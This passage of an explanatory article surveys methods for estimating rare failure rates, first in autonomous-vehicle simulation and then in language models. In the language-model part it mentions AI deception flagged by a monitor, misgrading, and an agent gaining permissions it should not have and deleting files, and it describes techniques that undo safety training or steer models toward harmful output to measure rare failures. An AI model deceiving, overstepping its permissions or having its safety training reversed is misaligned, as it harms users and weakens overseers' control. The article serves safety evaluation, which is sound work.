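Like CMA-ES, the *cross-entropy method* repeatedly fits a distribution to the scenarios with the lowest robustness. The distribution comes from a chosen family, such as bell curves, and the fit weights each scenario to account for how likely it is in real operation. Once the system fails in many of the sampled scenarios, the final distribution becomes the proposal. Suppose an aircraft fails in a strong crosswind from either side. A single bell curve fitted to both kinds of failure is centered at zero wind, where the aircraft is safe. If all the early failures have wind from the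 left, the curve shifts toward those winds and may never produce failures with wind from the right. A mixture of two curves would solve this, but the tester would have to know that two are needed.

*Multilevel splitting* needs no such family. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from p and run them.
2. Find the robustness value that 10% of the runs fall below.
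3. Discard the other 900 scenarios and replace them with copies of the 100 that remain.
4. Change the copies at random, in a way that preserves the proportions in p, and reject any change that raises robustness above the value from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the robustness value reaches zero, and multiply the shares from all the rounds.

Four rounds with a share of 10% each give 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. In theory, if the random changes in step 4 mix the samples well, the squared relative error grows only with log(1/P), while for plain Monte Carlo it grows with 1/P. In practice, a type of failure that looks safe until just before it happens may disappear in the first round, when only the 100 lowest-scoring scenarios are kept.

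*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly et al., 2020) replaces these strict limits with gradual ones. At each stage, the method multiplies the probability of a safe scenario by exp(−β · robustness) and leaves failing scenarios unchanged. With β = 1, a scenario with robustness 2 keeps 14% of its original probability, and with β = 5 it keeps 0.005%. The method uses gradients to find changes to a scenario that lower its robustness. *Bridge sampling* then estimates how much total probability remains from one stage to the next by comparing samples from both stages with a distribution between them. A neural network reshapes the samples so that neighboring stages overlap more.

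The researchers gave each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. The table shows typical relative errors, calculated from their mean squared errors over ten trials.

| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket landing in gusts | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
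| Small car climbing a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing car with camera input | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |

The rocket problem has 100 dimensions, so a large number of dimensions alone does not make these methods fail. The hill problem has only two, but its failures occupy an irregular region that random changes explore badly, and splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo. The racing simulator provides no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues had to compute them from a surrogate model. With those gradients, even their own method's estimate was off by about half.

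*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* uses a surrogate to choose new runs that cover the space, locate the boundary between passing and failing, and sample the regions where the surrogate predicts failure. It then uses the surrogate to estimate the failure probability by importance sampling. The paper reports better estimates with orders of magnitude fewer runs than other methods. The method was applied to a neural network that detects runways and used to supplement the US certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

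The quality of a surrogate limits how much it can help. In a test on a drone with 12 state variables, Dietrich and colleagues' surrogate missed some failures. The true failure probability was about 1.37%. After a million runs, their importance-sampling bound was 1.38% and the bound from plain random runs was 1.43%, so importance sampling improved the bound only slightly.

### Sampling the distribution of failures

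A tester who wants to repair a system may care more about which failures are typical than about their total probability. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, draw samples directly from the distribution of failures. They start from a disturbance, such as a sequence of sensor errors, and use gradients to move through the space of disturbances in large steps. A chain of steps can stay within one failure mode, so they run 10 or 20 chains from different starting points. The method requires a simulator that can calculate gradients, and it misses any failure mode that no chain reaches.

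The diffusion model that Warner and colleagues used on the truck needs no gradients. The method comes from *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). In the truck study, the program began with 500 random noise sequences. It kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trained the diffusion model on them, generated 500 new sequences and repeated the process.

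Of the nine collisions in the final 300 runs, five were planning failures and four were physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes. The nine collisions were far more likely under the noise model than those found by adaptive stress testing, with an average log-probability of −1,491 compared with −2,870. Adaptive stress testing rewards likely failures, but here it converged on a single pattern of unlikely ones.

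*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, using failures from plain Monte Carlo as the reference. The diffusion model scored 0.89 and the cross-entropy method 0.64 on a measure of how well their samples match the reference failures. The diffusion model covered 80% of the reference failures and missed some very rare ones, in which a vehicle steered abnormally after the collision.

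A set of typical failures does not by itself show how often failures occur. Lipkis and Agogino estimate that frequency in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025). They use adaptive stress testing to find a likely failure, start a chain of samples there, and measure how the samples change between ordinary behavior and certain failure. This is *path sampling*, a continuous version of bridge sampling.

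They tested it on a simple problem with a known answer, where failure means that random gusts push a drone down by 15 metres within five seconds. The true probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹², and they estimated 8.6 × 10⁻¹² from about ten million runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 100 billion runs to produce one failure. But this problem has one simple path to failure. In a system with several, a chain that starts at the most likely failure may not reach the others.

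### Crash rates in simulated traffic

Norden and colleagues made what they call the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance software, on a simulated highway with five other cars, varying the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behavior. Each run lasted up to ten seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

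About 1 in 10,000 runs failed. At 20 metres per second, that is one failure in about 1,250 miles. For these rare events, splitting alone had as little as a tenth of the variance of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. For events more common than 1 in 1,000, plain Monte Carlo was better. The researchers then trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found and used it as the proposal. This reduced the number of runs needed, including those spent on splitting, by a factor of about 100.

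Many of the failures occurred in heavy rain or direct sunlight. In one, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner made poor use of this information and accelerated into the car. Neither component failed badly on its own, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained simulated drivers to challenge the tested car. According to Mcity, the university's test facility, they removed uneventful driving from the training data, leaving the dangerous moments. They tested a real car on a track with simulated traffic around it, and reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

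A more recent study from the same university, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimates a crash rate for the open-source system Autoware.Universe in city traffic. At each time step, for every maneuver that a nearby vehicle could make, the testing program multiplies the maneuver's probability in real traffic by the chance that it would cause a crash. It then adds up these products for each vehicle, picks the vehicle with the highest total, and makes that vehicle's dangerous maneuvers more frequent.

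All the other vehicles behave naturally, so their ratios are 1 and add no variation to the weights. The program estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. The method should therefore speed up testing less for failures that a human driver would easily avoid.

In about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The tests also revealed unexpected failures. In one, Autoware tried to plan a new path around a car entering a small roundabout and got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

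At such a high crash rate, plain Monte Carlo would need only about 33,000 simulated miles for an error of 10%, because that distance would produce 100 crashes. For a system as safe as a human driver, it would need 33 million miles. Importance sampling is therefore most valuable for systems that rarely fail, but its estimates are also hardest to check for those systems, because plain Monte Carlo produces few failures for comparison.

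### Errors in the assumed distribution

All these estimates depend on p(x) and the simulator. If the proposal omits fog but p includes it, random runs from p can reveal the mistake. If p also omits fog, the calculation gives it a probability of zero, and no method or number of runs will correct that. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can make up for unrealistic images or unrealistic models of human behavior.

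When failures are rare, small errors in p can cause large errors in the estimated failure probability. In Lipkis and Agogino's drone problem, the probability of failure comes from the far tail of a bell curve. If the gusts were 10% stronger than assumed, that probability would be more than 50 times as high. An estimate with a statistical error of 10% can therefore still be wrong by a factor of 50.

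Testers can respond with a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions. With importance sampling, this often needs no new simulations, because testers can reweight the same runs by p′(x)/q(x), where p′ is the alternative distribution. In the first rain example, raising the share of rainy drives from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the weight of each rain failure and gives an estimate of 2 in 10,000. A tester who is unsure about the weather can report the full range of estimates. Reweighting works only for conditions that the runs drawn from q cover well enough.

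Changing the assumptions can also reveal failures that a formal proof doesn't cover. The controller in Sinha and colleagues' hill problem had been proven to always succeed when the car starts at rest. When they gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.

Another response is to calibrate the simulator on road data. In the Michigan study, simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the mix of crash types matched real statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* reports 2.93 crashes per million miles for the simulated human drivers and 3.00 on Michigan roads. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers tuned the simulation to crash data. A stronger test would tune the simulation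 on data from one city and predict the crashes in another.

A simulation that matches the crash rate of human drivers may still get Autoware's rate wrong. The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of all vehicles instead of sensor data, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by faulty perception. Even if the simulation overstated Autoware's crash rate by a factor of ten, though, the system would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver, and the conclusion would hold. If a system appeared 20% safer than a human driver, the same error would make the result meaningless.

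Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as a requirement that the sensors must meet, so they do not need to measure real sensor noise. They argue that a truck whose sensors are better than required should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. This is plausible for ordinary measurement errors, but real sensors can also fail to detect a car for a full second, and a model of small position errors does not include such failures.

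Comparisons between systems can be more reliable than absolute rates, because errors in the simulator may affect both systems similarly. Sinha and colleagues compared two racing programs with average scores of 903 and 899. Although the averages were almost the same, the programs' probabilities of a very low score were about 2.5 and 0.95 in 100,000. But some simulator errors favor one system over another, as a simulator with perfect visibility would favor a car with a poor camera.

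Road records can test a simulated failure rate only if both count the same events. OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles by 2019. At one failure per 1,250 miles, it would have failed about 8,000 times. Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents, but this doesn't refute their estimate, because human drivers supervise OpenPilot and can take over, and most of the cars also have radar, which the simulation left out. Testers could make the comparison fairer by simulating the driver and the radar too, then comparing how often the driver has to intervene. Interventions are much more common than crashes, so a few thousand miles of driving could show whether the simulated intervention rate is roughly right.

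## Estimating rare failure rates of language models

A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per use has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a billion independent uses, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.63. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

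Developers usually measure failure rates by counting failures, as in two examples from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026). OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of the answers. Another study found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini, which shows only that the rate is probably below 0.11%. Measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% this way would take about 100 billion runs.

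### Four different probabilities

A language model's "failure rate" can mean several things, depending on what varies from one use to the next:

| What varies | Question |
| --- | --- |
| The input, for a model without randomness | How often does a random input produce a given output? |
| The number of queries | How risky is the worst query when there are many more of them? |
| The output, for one fixed prompt | How often do the model's own random choices end in failure? |
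| The users | How often does the model fail if a certain share of users attack it? |

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate how often a language model outputs a particular token (a word or part of a word) when its inputs are random. The models always pick the most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Wu and Hilton point out that sampling n inputs is little help in estimating probabilities far below 1/n, because the token will almost always appear zero times, whether its true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

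*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small set of queries to a larger one. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries grow predictably with the size of the set. Suppose the highest is 1 in a million among 1,000 queries and 1 in 100,000 among 10,000 queries. If every tenfold increase in queries has the same effect, the highest among ten million queries will be 1 in 100.

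"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports that its forecasts of behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. But these forecasts assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. If a developer gives the model a new tool, users may start sending requests that the forecasts don't cover.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, consider a population in which a share η of users attack the model. They use the approximation

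P(failure) ≈ η · P(failure given an attack)

If 1 in 1,000 users attack and 5% to 25% of attacks succeed, the failure probability is between 5 and 25 in 100,000. SCARCE estimates this probability with multilevel splitting, using a score computed from the judge model's internal signals. Its estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%.

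Under this formula, a tester hardly needs splitting. If attacks succeed 10% of the time, 1,000 simulated attacks measure that rate with a typical relative error of 9.5%, and the tester can multiply the result by η. Estimating η, the share of users who attack, is harder. If 1 in 100 users attack instead of 1 in 1,000, the failure probability is ten times as high. The formula also leaves out failures that ordinary users cause by accident.

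Most recent methods address the remaining case, random outputs for a fixed prompt.

### Why text is difficult

Whether an agent deleted important data is a yes-or-no matter, so a search has no graded score like robustness to guide it.

The ideal score for a half-finished output would be the probability that it will end in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why testers can't compute it. They would have to check every possible continuation and add up the probabilities of those that fail. The 2019 model GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. Before the model has written anything, the ideal score is the failure probability that testers are trying to estimate.

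Importance sampling has a further problem with text. The tester samples from an altered model that fails more often, and the weight of each output is a product of many ratios, as in long simulations, with one ratio per token:

w = (p₁/q₁) · (p₂/q₂) · … · (p_L/q_L)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the original and the altered model gave to the i-th token. After 1,000 tokens, the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, if every ratio is 0.99, and about 21,000 if every ratio is 1.01. These weights differ by a factor of almost 500 million, even though the two models give nearly the same probability to each token. A few outputs with large weights can then determine the whole estimate.

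The altered model must also cover the different ways a failure can happen. Otherwise, the estimate will usually miss some of them, as the estimate from rainy and dry drives missed fog.

### Iterative Unalignment

The method that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026 trains an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event often, while keeping the copy close to the original:

1. The tester fixes a prompt, defines the event, and chooses a guide score that gradients can increase. If the event is that a certain word appears, the guide score is the average log-probability of that word at each step.
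2. The copy writes 128 outputs.
3. The program adjusts the copy's weights to increase S − λR, where S is the average guide score, R measures how far the copy has drifted from the original, and λ sets how much drift counts.
4. The program computes the effective sample size, which falls when a few outputs have most of the weight. If it is below a target, λ goes up, and if it is above, λ goes down.
5. After 300 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program freezes the copy, draws new outputs and averages the weights of those that contain the event, counting the others as zero.

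For each token position, the drift R adds

Σ q(u) · log(q(u)/p(u)), over every token u in the vocabulary

Because the sum includes tokens that the copy didn't choose, even an output without the event shows how far the copy has drifted.

Two quantities determine the precision of the final estimate. If r is the share of the copy's outputs that contain the event, and D measures how uneven the weights of those outputs are, then with N outputs

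(relative error)² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The program's target effective sample size is 10% of the number of outputs that contain the event, which corresponds to D = 9. With r = 30% and N = 128, the typical error would be about 50%.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events and two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a particular token within 10 to 50 tokens. They could estimate the true probability of these events without waiting for the token to appear, because the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step of an ordinary output. Adding up the target token's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate. For example, if the target has a probability of 1 in 10 billion at each of 50 steps, that output contributes 5 in a billion.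 With about a million outputs, they estimated the probability of an event near 4 in a billion to within 0.74%.

On GPT-2 Small, Iterative Unalignment, even including its training, needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing time that counting would need for token events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. With 50-token outputs, it took about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while counting would take about 92 million.

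With only 128 samples, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. This is much larger than the 50% calculated above, which suggests that the weights are more uneven than the program can detect. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can seem adequate even when whole groups of relevant outputs are missing, as happened in the fog example.

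The method also used 38,400 training outputs in addition to the 128 samples, so it is inefficient for common events. It took about 146 times as much computing time as counting to estimate the 0.66% probability that "the", "was" and "and" all appear within ten tokens. When "connect" replaced "and", the probability fell to 3.7 in a million and the method was 11 times as efficient as counting. Larger models may also require more samples. For ten-token outputs and events of similar rarity, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many as GPT-2 Small.

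Real failures rarely have such a convenient guide score. Suppose an agent gains permissions it shouldn't have and then deletes files. Yang and colleagues suggest using the delete command as the guide, since the failure can't happen without it. The copy would issue many harmless or unsuccessful delete commands, which wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate. A guide that covers only one of several ways to delete files is more dangerous, because the copy may rarely produce the others. In a small experiment with word events, the error grew as the guide matched the event less closely, whether the guide was too broad or too narrow.

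### Other ways to reach rare outputs

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's internal signals without changing its weights. They add a *steering vector*, a direction in those signals that makes harmful output more likely, and adjust its strength. They choose one altered model using a subset of the queries, then use that model for all the queries.

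They also let the steered model write only the beginning of an output and switch back to the original model for the rest, so every ratio after the switch is exactly 1. If the steered model writes 20 of 1,000 tokens at a ratio of 0.99, the weight is 0.82, compared with 0.00004 if it writes all 1,000. This should help most when the first few words determine whether the model will comply with a harmful request. It should help less when an agent makes its mistake near the end of a long task.

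According to Yang and colleagues, steering needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as counting to estimate the rate of harmful outputs with a probability of around 1 in 10,000. But a tester needs examples of the behavior to build the steering vector, and there may be none for a one-in-a-billion failure.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chains. They take a finished output, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They are more likely to keep the new version if it has more of the property they are looking for. In the long run, this samples outputs in proportion to

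p(y) · exp(−λ · φ(y))

where φ(y) is the output's score and λ sets the direction and strength of the bias. They run chains with several values of λ and combine the results. The factor p(y) cancels out of the weights, so small differences per token no longer multiply. They tested this on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, asking, for example, how often it writes text that is very hard to read.

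A chain that changes one ending at a time may never reach an isolated rare output. Yang and colleagues ran both methods on five token events, giving the Markov chains 1.38 times as much computing time:

| Target token | True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mere | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| atten | 11 in a million | 7.5 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
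| iminary | 1.8 in a million | 2.4 in a million | 0 |
| sembly | 12 in 100 million | 9.4 in 100 million | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 in 100 million | 1.3 in 100 million | 0 |

They used the same bias strengths for every event, so tuning might have helped the chains with the rarer ones.

The *weighted ensembles* of Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. The program pauses generation at intervals, groups the unfinished outputs, and gives more continuations to groups that seem more likely to end in failure. Suppose 100 unfinished stories each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them are turning nasty. The program replaces the 98 harmless stories with 50 copies drawn from them, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. It replaces the two nasty ones with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the nasty copies end in failure, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004 =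 0.2%. Ordinary sampling with 100 stories would probably have found no failure. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but bad groups make it imprecise.

For a story prompt that leads to a toxic ending in about 1.2 of 100,000 cases, the best version of the method needed about half as many samples as counting toxic endings. Grouping unfinished stories by how toxic they were so far took 2.6 times as many samples as counting, probably because the ending is usually hard to predict from the first words. Initially grouping them by the model's internal signals worked better.

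On this prompt, the best weighted ensemble was modestly more precise than counting, while activation steering was less precise. With 14,336 outputs per run, estimates from counting would vary by about 2.9 in 100,000 from run to run, compared with 2.0 for the ensemble and 3.7 for Liu and colleagues' runs of activation steering. Steering had done much better in its developers' own tests.

Weighted ensembles can also be more accurate if the definition of failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues set up each method for very toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate how often the model writes moderately toxic ones. The true rate was about 29 in 100,000. One weighted ensemble gave an estimate of 28.5, while steering gave 12 because it had concentrated on very toxic stories.

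*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to a model's internal signals, using Wu and Hilton's random inputs. The method can adjust these signals gradually because they are continuous, unlike words. It fits a probability distribution to the signals from ordinary inputs, then moves in stages toward signals that produce the target token. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well the distribution fits. An older method splits each recorded signal into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 1,000 recordings yield a million combinations. It tends to overestimate the token's probability because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not.

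For testers who can't see a model's internals, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, which also estimates a rare probability through a series of increasingly severe events.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues start from the training that made a failure rare. Their method, ALE, compares a model before and after safety training and pushes it in the opposite direction. For each possible next token u,

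log p_α(u) = log p_before(u) + α · [log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)] − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the safety-trained model and α = 0 the earlier one. Larger values undo more than the training did.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, completes a function that compares two secret codes. The function should use a comparison that always takes the same time, because an ordinary equality test may let an attacker learn something about the secret from the response time. Two thousand ordinary runs typically produce no failures.

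ALE first generates 128 outputs at each of several values of α and measures how far they drift from the earlier model's outputs, without checking whether any fail. It uses these measurements to pick an α where failures should be common but the failure rate should not yet be close to 100%. In the example, it picked α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 outputs failed.

The program then calculates how fast the log-probability of each failing output rises with α. The average over the failing outputs is the slope s of the log failure rate. If that slope stays constant, the failure rate of the safety-trained model is

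(124/1,024) · exp(−5.5 · s)

because α = −1 is 5.5 units away. For illustration, a slope of 1.5 would give 3.2 in 100,000. A slope of 1.7 would give 1.1 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope can change the answer by a factor of three.

In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from counting. The rarest failures had probabilities of a few in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling. Both approaches worked for short expressions, where the failure has only one form. For longer functions, which can fail in several ways, the results depended on whether the amplified model had produced the same faulty programs as the real one. The table shows five of the 12 cases, with each estimate divided by the rate from counting, so 1 is a perfect result.

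| Rate from counting | Share of real failures also seen in amplified outputs | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first case, reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of the rate from counting. The interval was narrow because the outputs agreed with one another, but none of them contained the failures that mattered. A tester wouldn't have known the estimate was too low, because calculating the second column requires observing the failures that the method is meant to do without. But the tester would have seen that extrapolation and reweighting disagreed by a factor of 100, which is a good reason to distrust both.

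The methods differ in what they require and how far researchers have checked them:

| Method | What the tester needs | Checked on | Rarest checked rate | Source of the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights, a guide score | Word events, up to 2.6 billion parameters | About 1 in a billion | Token probabilities |
| Activation steering | Internal signals, examples of the failure | Harmful outputs | About 1 in 10,000 | Counting, with a model as judge |
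| Markov chains | A score for finished outputs | Word events, about 120 million parameters | About 1 in 100,000 | Token probabilities |
| Weighted ensembles | A score for unfinished outputs; internal signals help | Toxic stories, 33 million parameters | About 1 in 100,000 | Counting |
| Splitting on internal signals | Internal signals, a fitted distribution | Single tokens, one to four layers | About 1 in a billion | Counting, with few hits |
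| ALE | Token probabilities before and after training | Short code, 8 billion parameters | A few in 100,000 | Counting |

### Checking an estimate of something very rare

When the reference failure rate comes from counting failures, it can be too uncertain to show which method is better. For the toxic story prompt, Liu and colleagues generated 1,048,576 ordinary outputs and found a rate of 1.24 in 100,000, which means that only 13 outputs were failures. A count of 13 has a typical error of 28%. They report that the average estimate from their best versions was within 1% to 4% of this reference rate, while a rival method was off by 10.5%. Both differences are smaller than the reference's typical error, so they don't show which method is more accurate.

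The choice of error measure also matters. If the true rate is 1 in a million, the squared error is 100 times larger for an estimate of 10 in a million than for one of 0.1 in a million, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. A method that always gives an estimate near zero can therefore look good, even though an estimate that is far too low is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

Yang and colleagues measure errors in orders of magnitude, so that ten times too high and ten times too low count the same. They treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong. Parulekar and Liu want a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the tester decide which mistake costs more. For a true rate q and an estimate p, their penalty is

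∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−a) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and a sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With ε close to zero and a = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high gets the same penalty as one ten times too low. With a = 2, the penalty is log(p/q) + q/p − 1, which is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. At every setting, the penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the true rate, which makes it a *proper scoring rule*: a method can't improve its expected score by deliberately reporting a higher or lower rate than it estimated.

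In the experiments, the ranking of the methods depended on the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, splitting beat the older recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, the older method could win because it tends to overestimate. A tester should therefore choose the penalties before seeing the results.

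### From word counts to deployed agents

These experiments still differ greatly from testing an email agent at work. Yang and colleagues kept their models small because they needed many repeated estimates for hundreds of events. Their token experiments alone took about 25 million passes through the models, each on 128 sequences.

Their outputs were also at most 50 tokens long, while an agent may write tens of thousands. Making a one-in-a-billion event happen in 30% of outputs requires a total drift R of at least about 5.6, however long the outputs are. But a training method will also cause some drift that does nothing to produce the event, and this drift grows with length. At 0.01 per token, it adds 0.5 over 50 tokens but 500 over 50,000, enough to make the weights useless.

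Checking whether an output contains a particular word is simple, but identifying most real failures requires judging the output. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs, a true failure rate of 1 in a million will be measured as 101 in a million, however precise the sampling method is.

An agent's environment adds randomness, because a search may return different results or a user may reply differently. Importance sampling can handle this in principle. If the environment responds in the same way to the original and the altered agent, the probabilities of its responses cancel in the weight, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's own tokens. None of the studies described here tested this. Altering the agent also doesn't make rare environments more common. If an agent fails only when its inbox is large enough to trigger compaction, the tester still has to include large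 inboxes.

The failure rate estimated for one prompt can also be far from the average over all prompts. Suppose an agent fails once in a billion runs on 99.9% of prompts and once in 1,000 runs on the other 0.1%. Its overall failure rate is about one in a million, a thousand times the rate on a typical prompt. Dorman and colleagues suggest making precise estimates for a few prompts and extending them to many more with the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues. The errors of both steps would then add up.

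How well a tester can estimate a failure rate today depends mainly on the rate itself and on access to the model. If failures occur more than about once in 10,000 runs and each run takes little compute, counting failures is simple and works for any system, although estimating the rate to within 10% can take up to a million runs. For rates down to a few in 100,000 on short coding tasks, a tester who has an open model's token probabilities from before and after safety training can expect ALE's estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate in most cases and off by a factor of five or eight in a few. For rates near one in a billion, the verified results cover single tokens in small models, where estimates from 128 samples were off by up to a factor of about 16.

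Such rough estimates can still be useful if they are far from the failure rate a developer will accept. If the developer accepts one failure in a million uses, an estimate of one in a billion is well below that limit even if it is wrong by a factor of 16, but with an estimate of one in ten million, the true rate could be 1.6 in a million. None of these studies offers a verified estimate at either level for an agent that uses tools over long tasks. A tester would have to count failures instead, and would need about three million independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.
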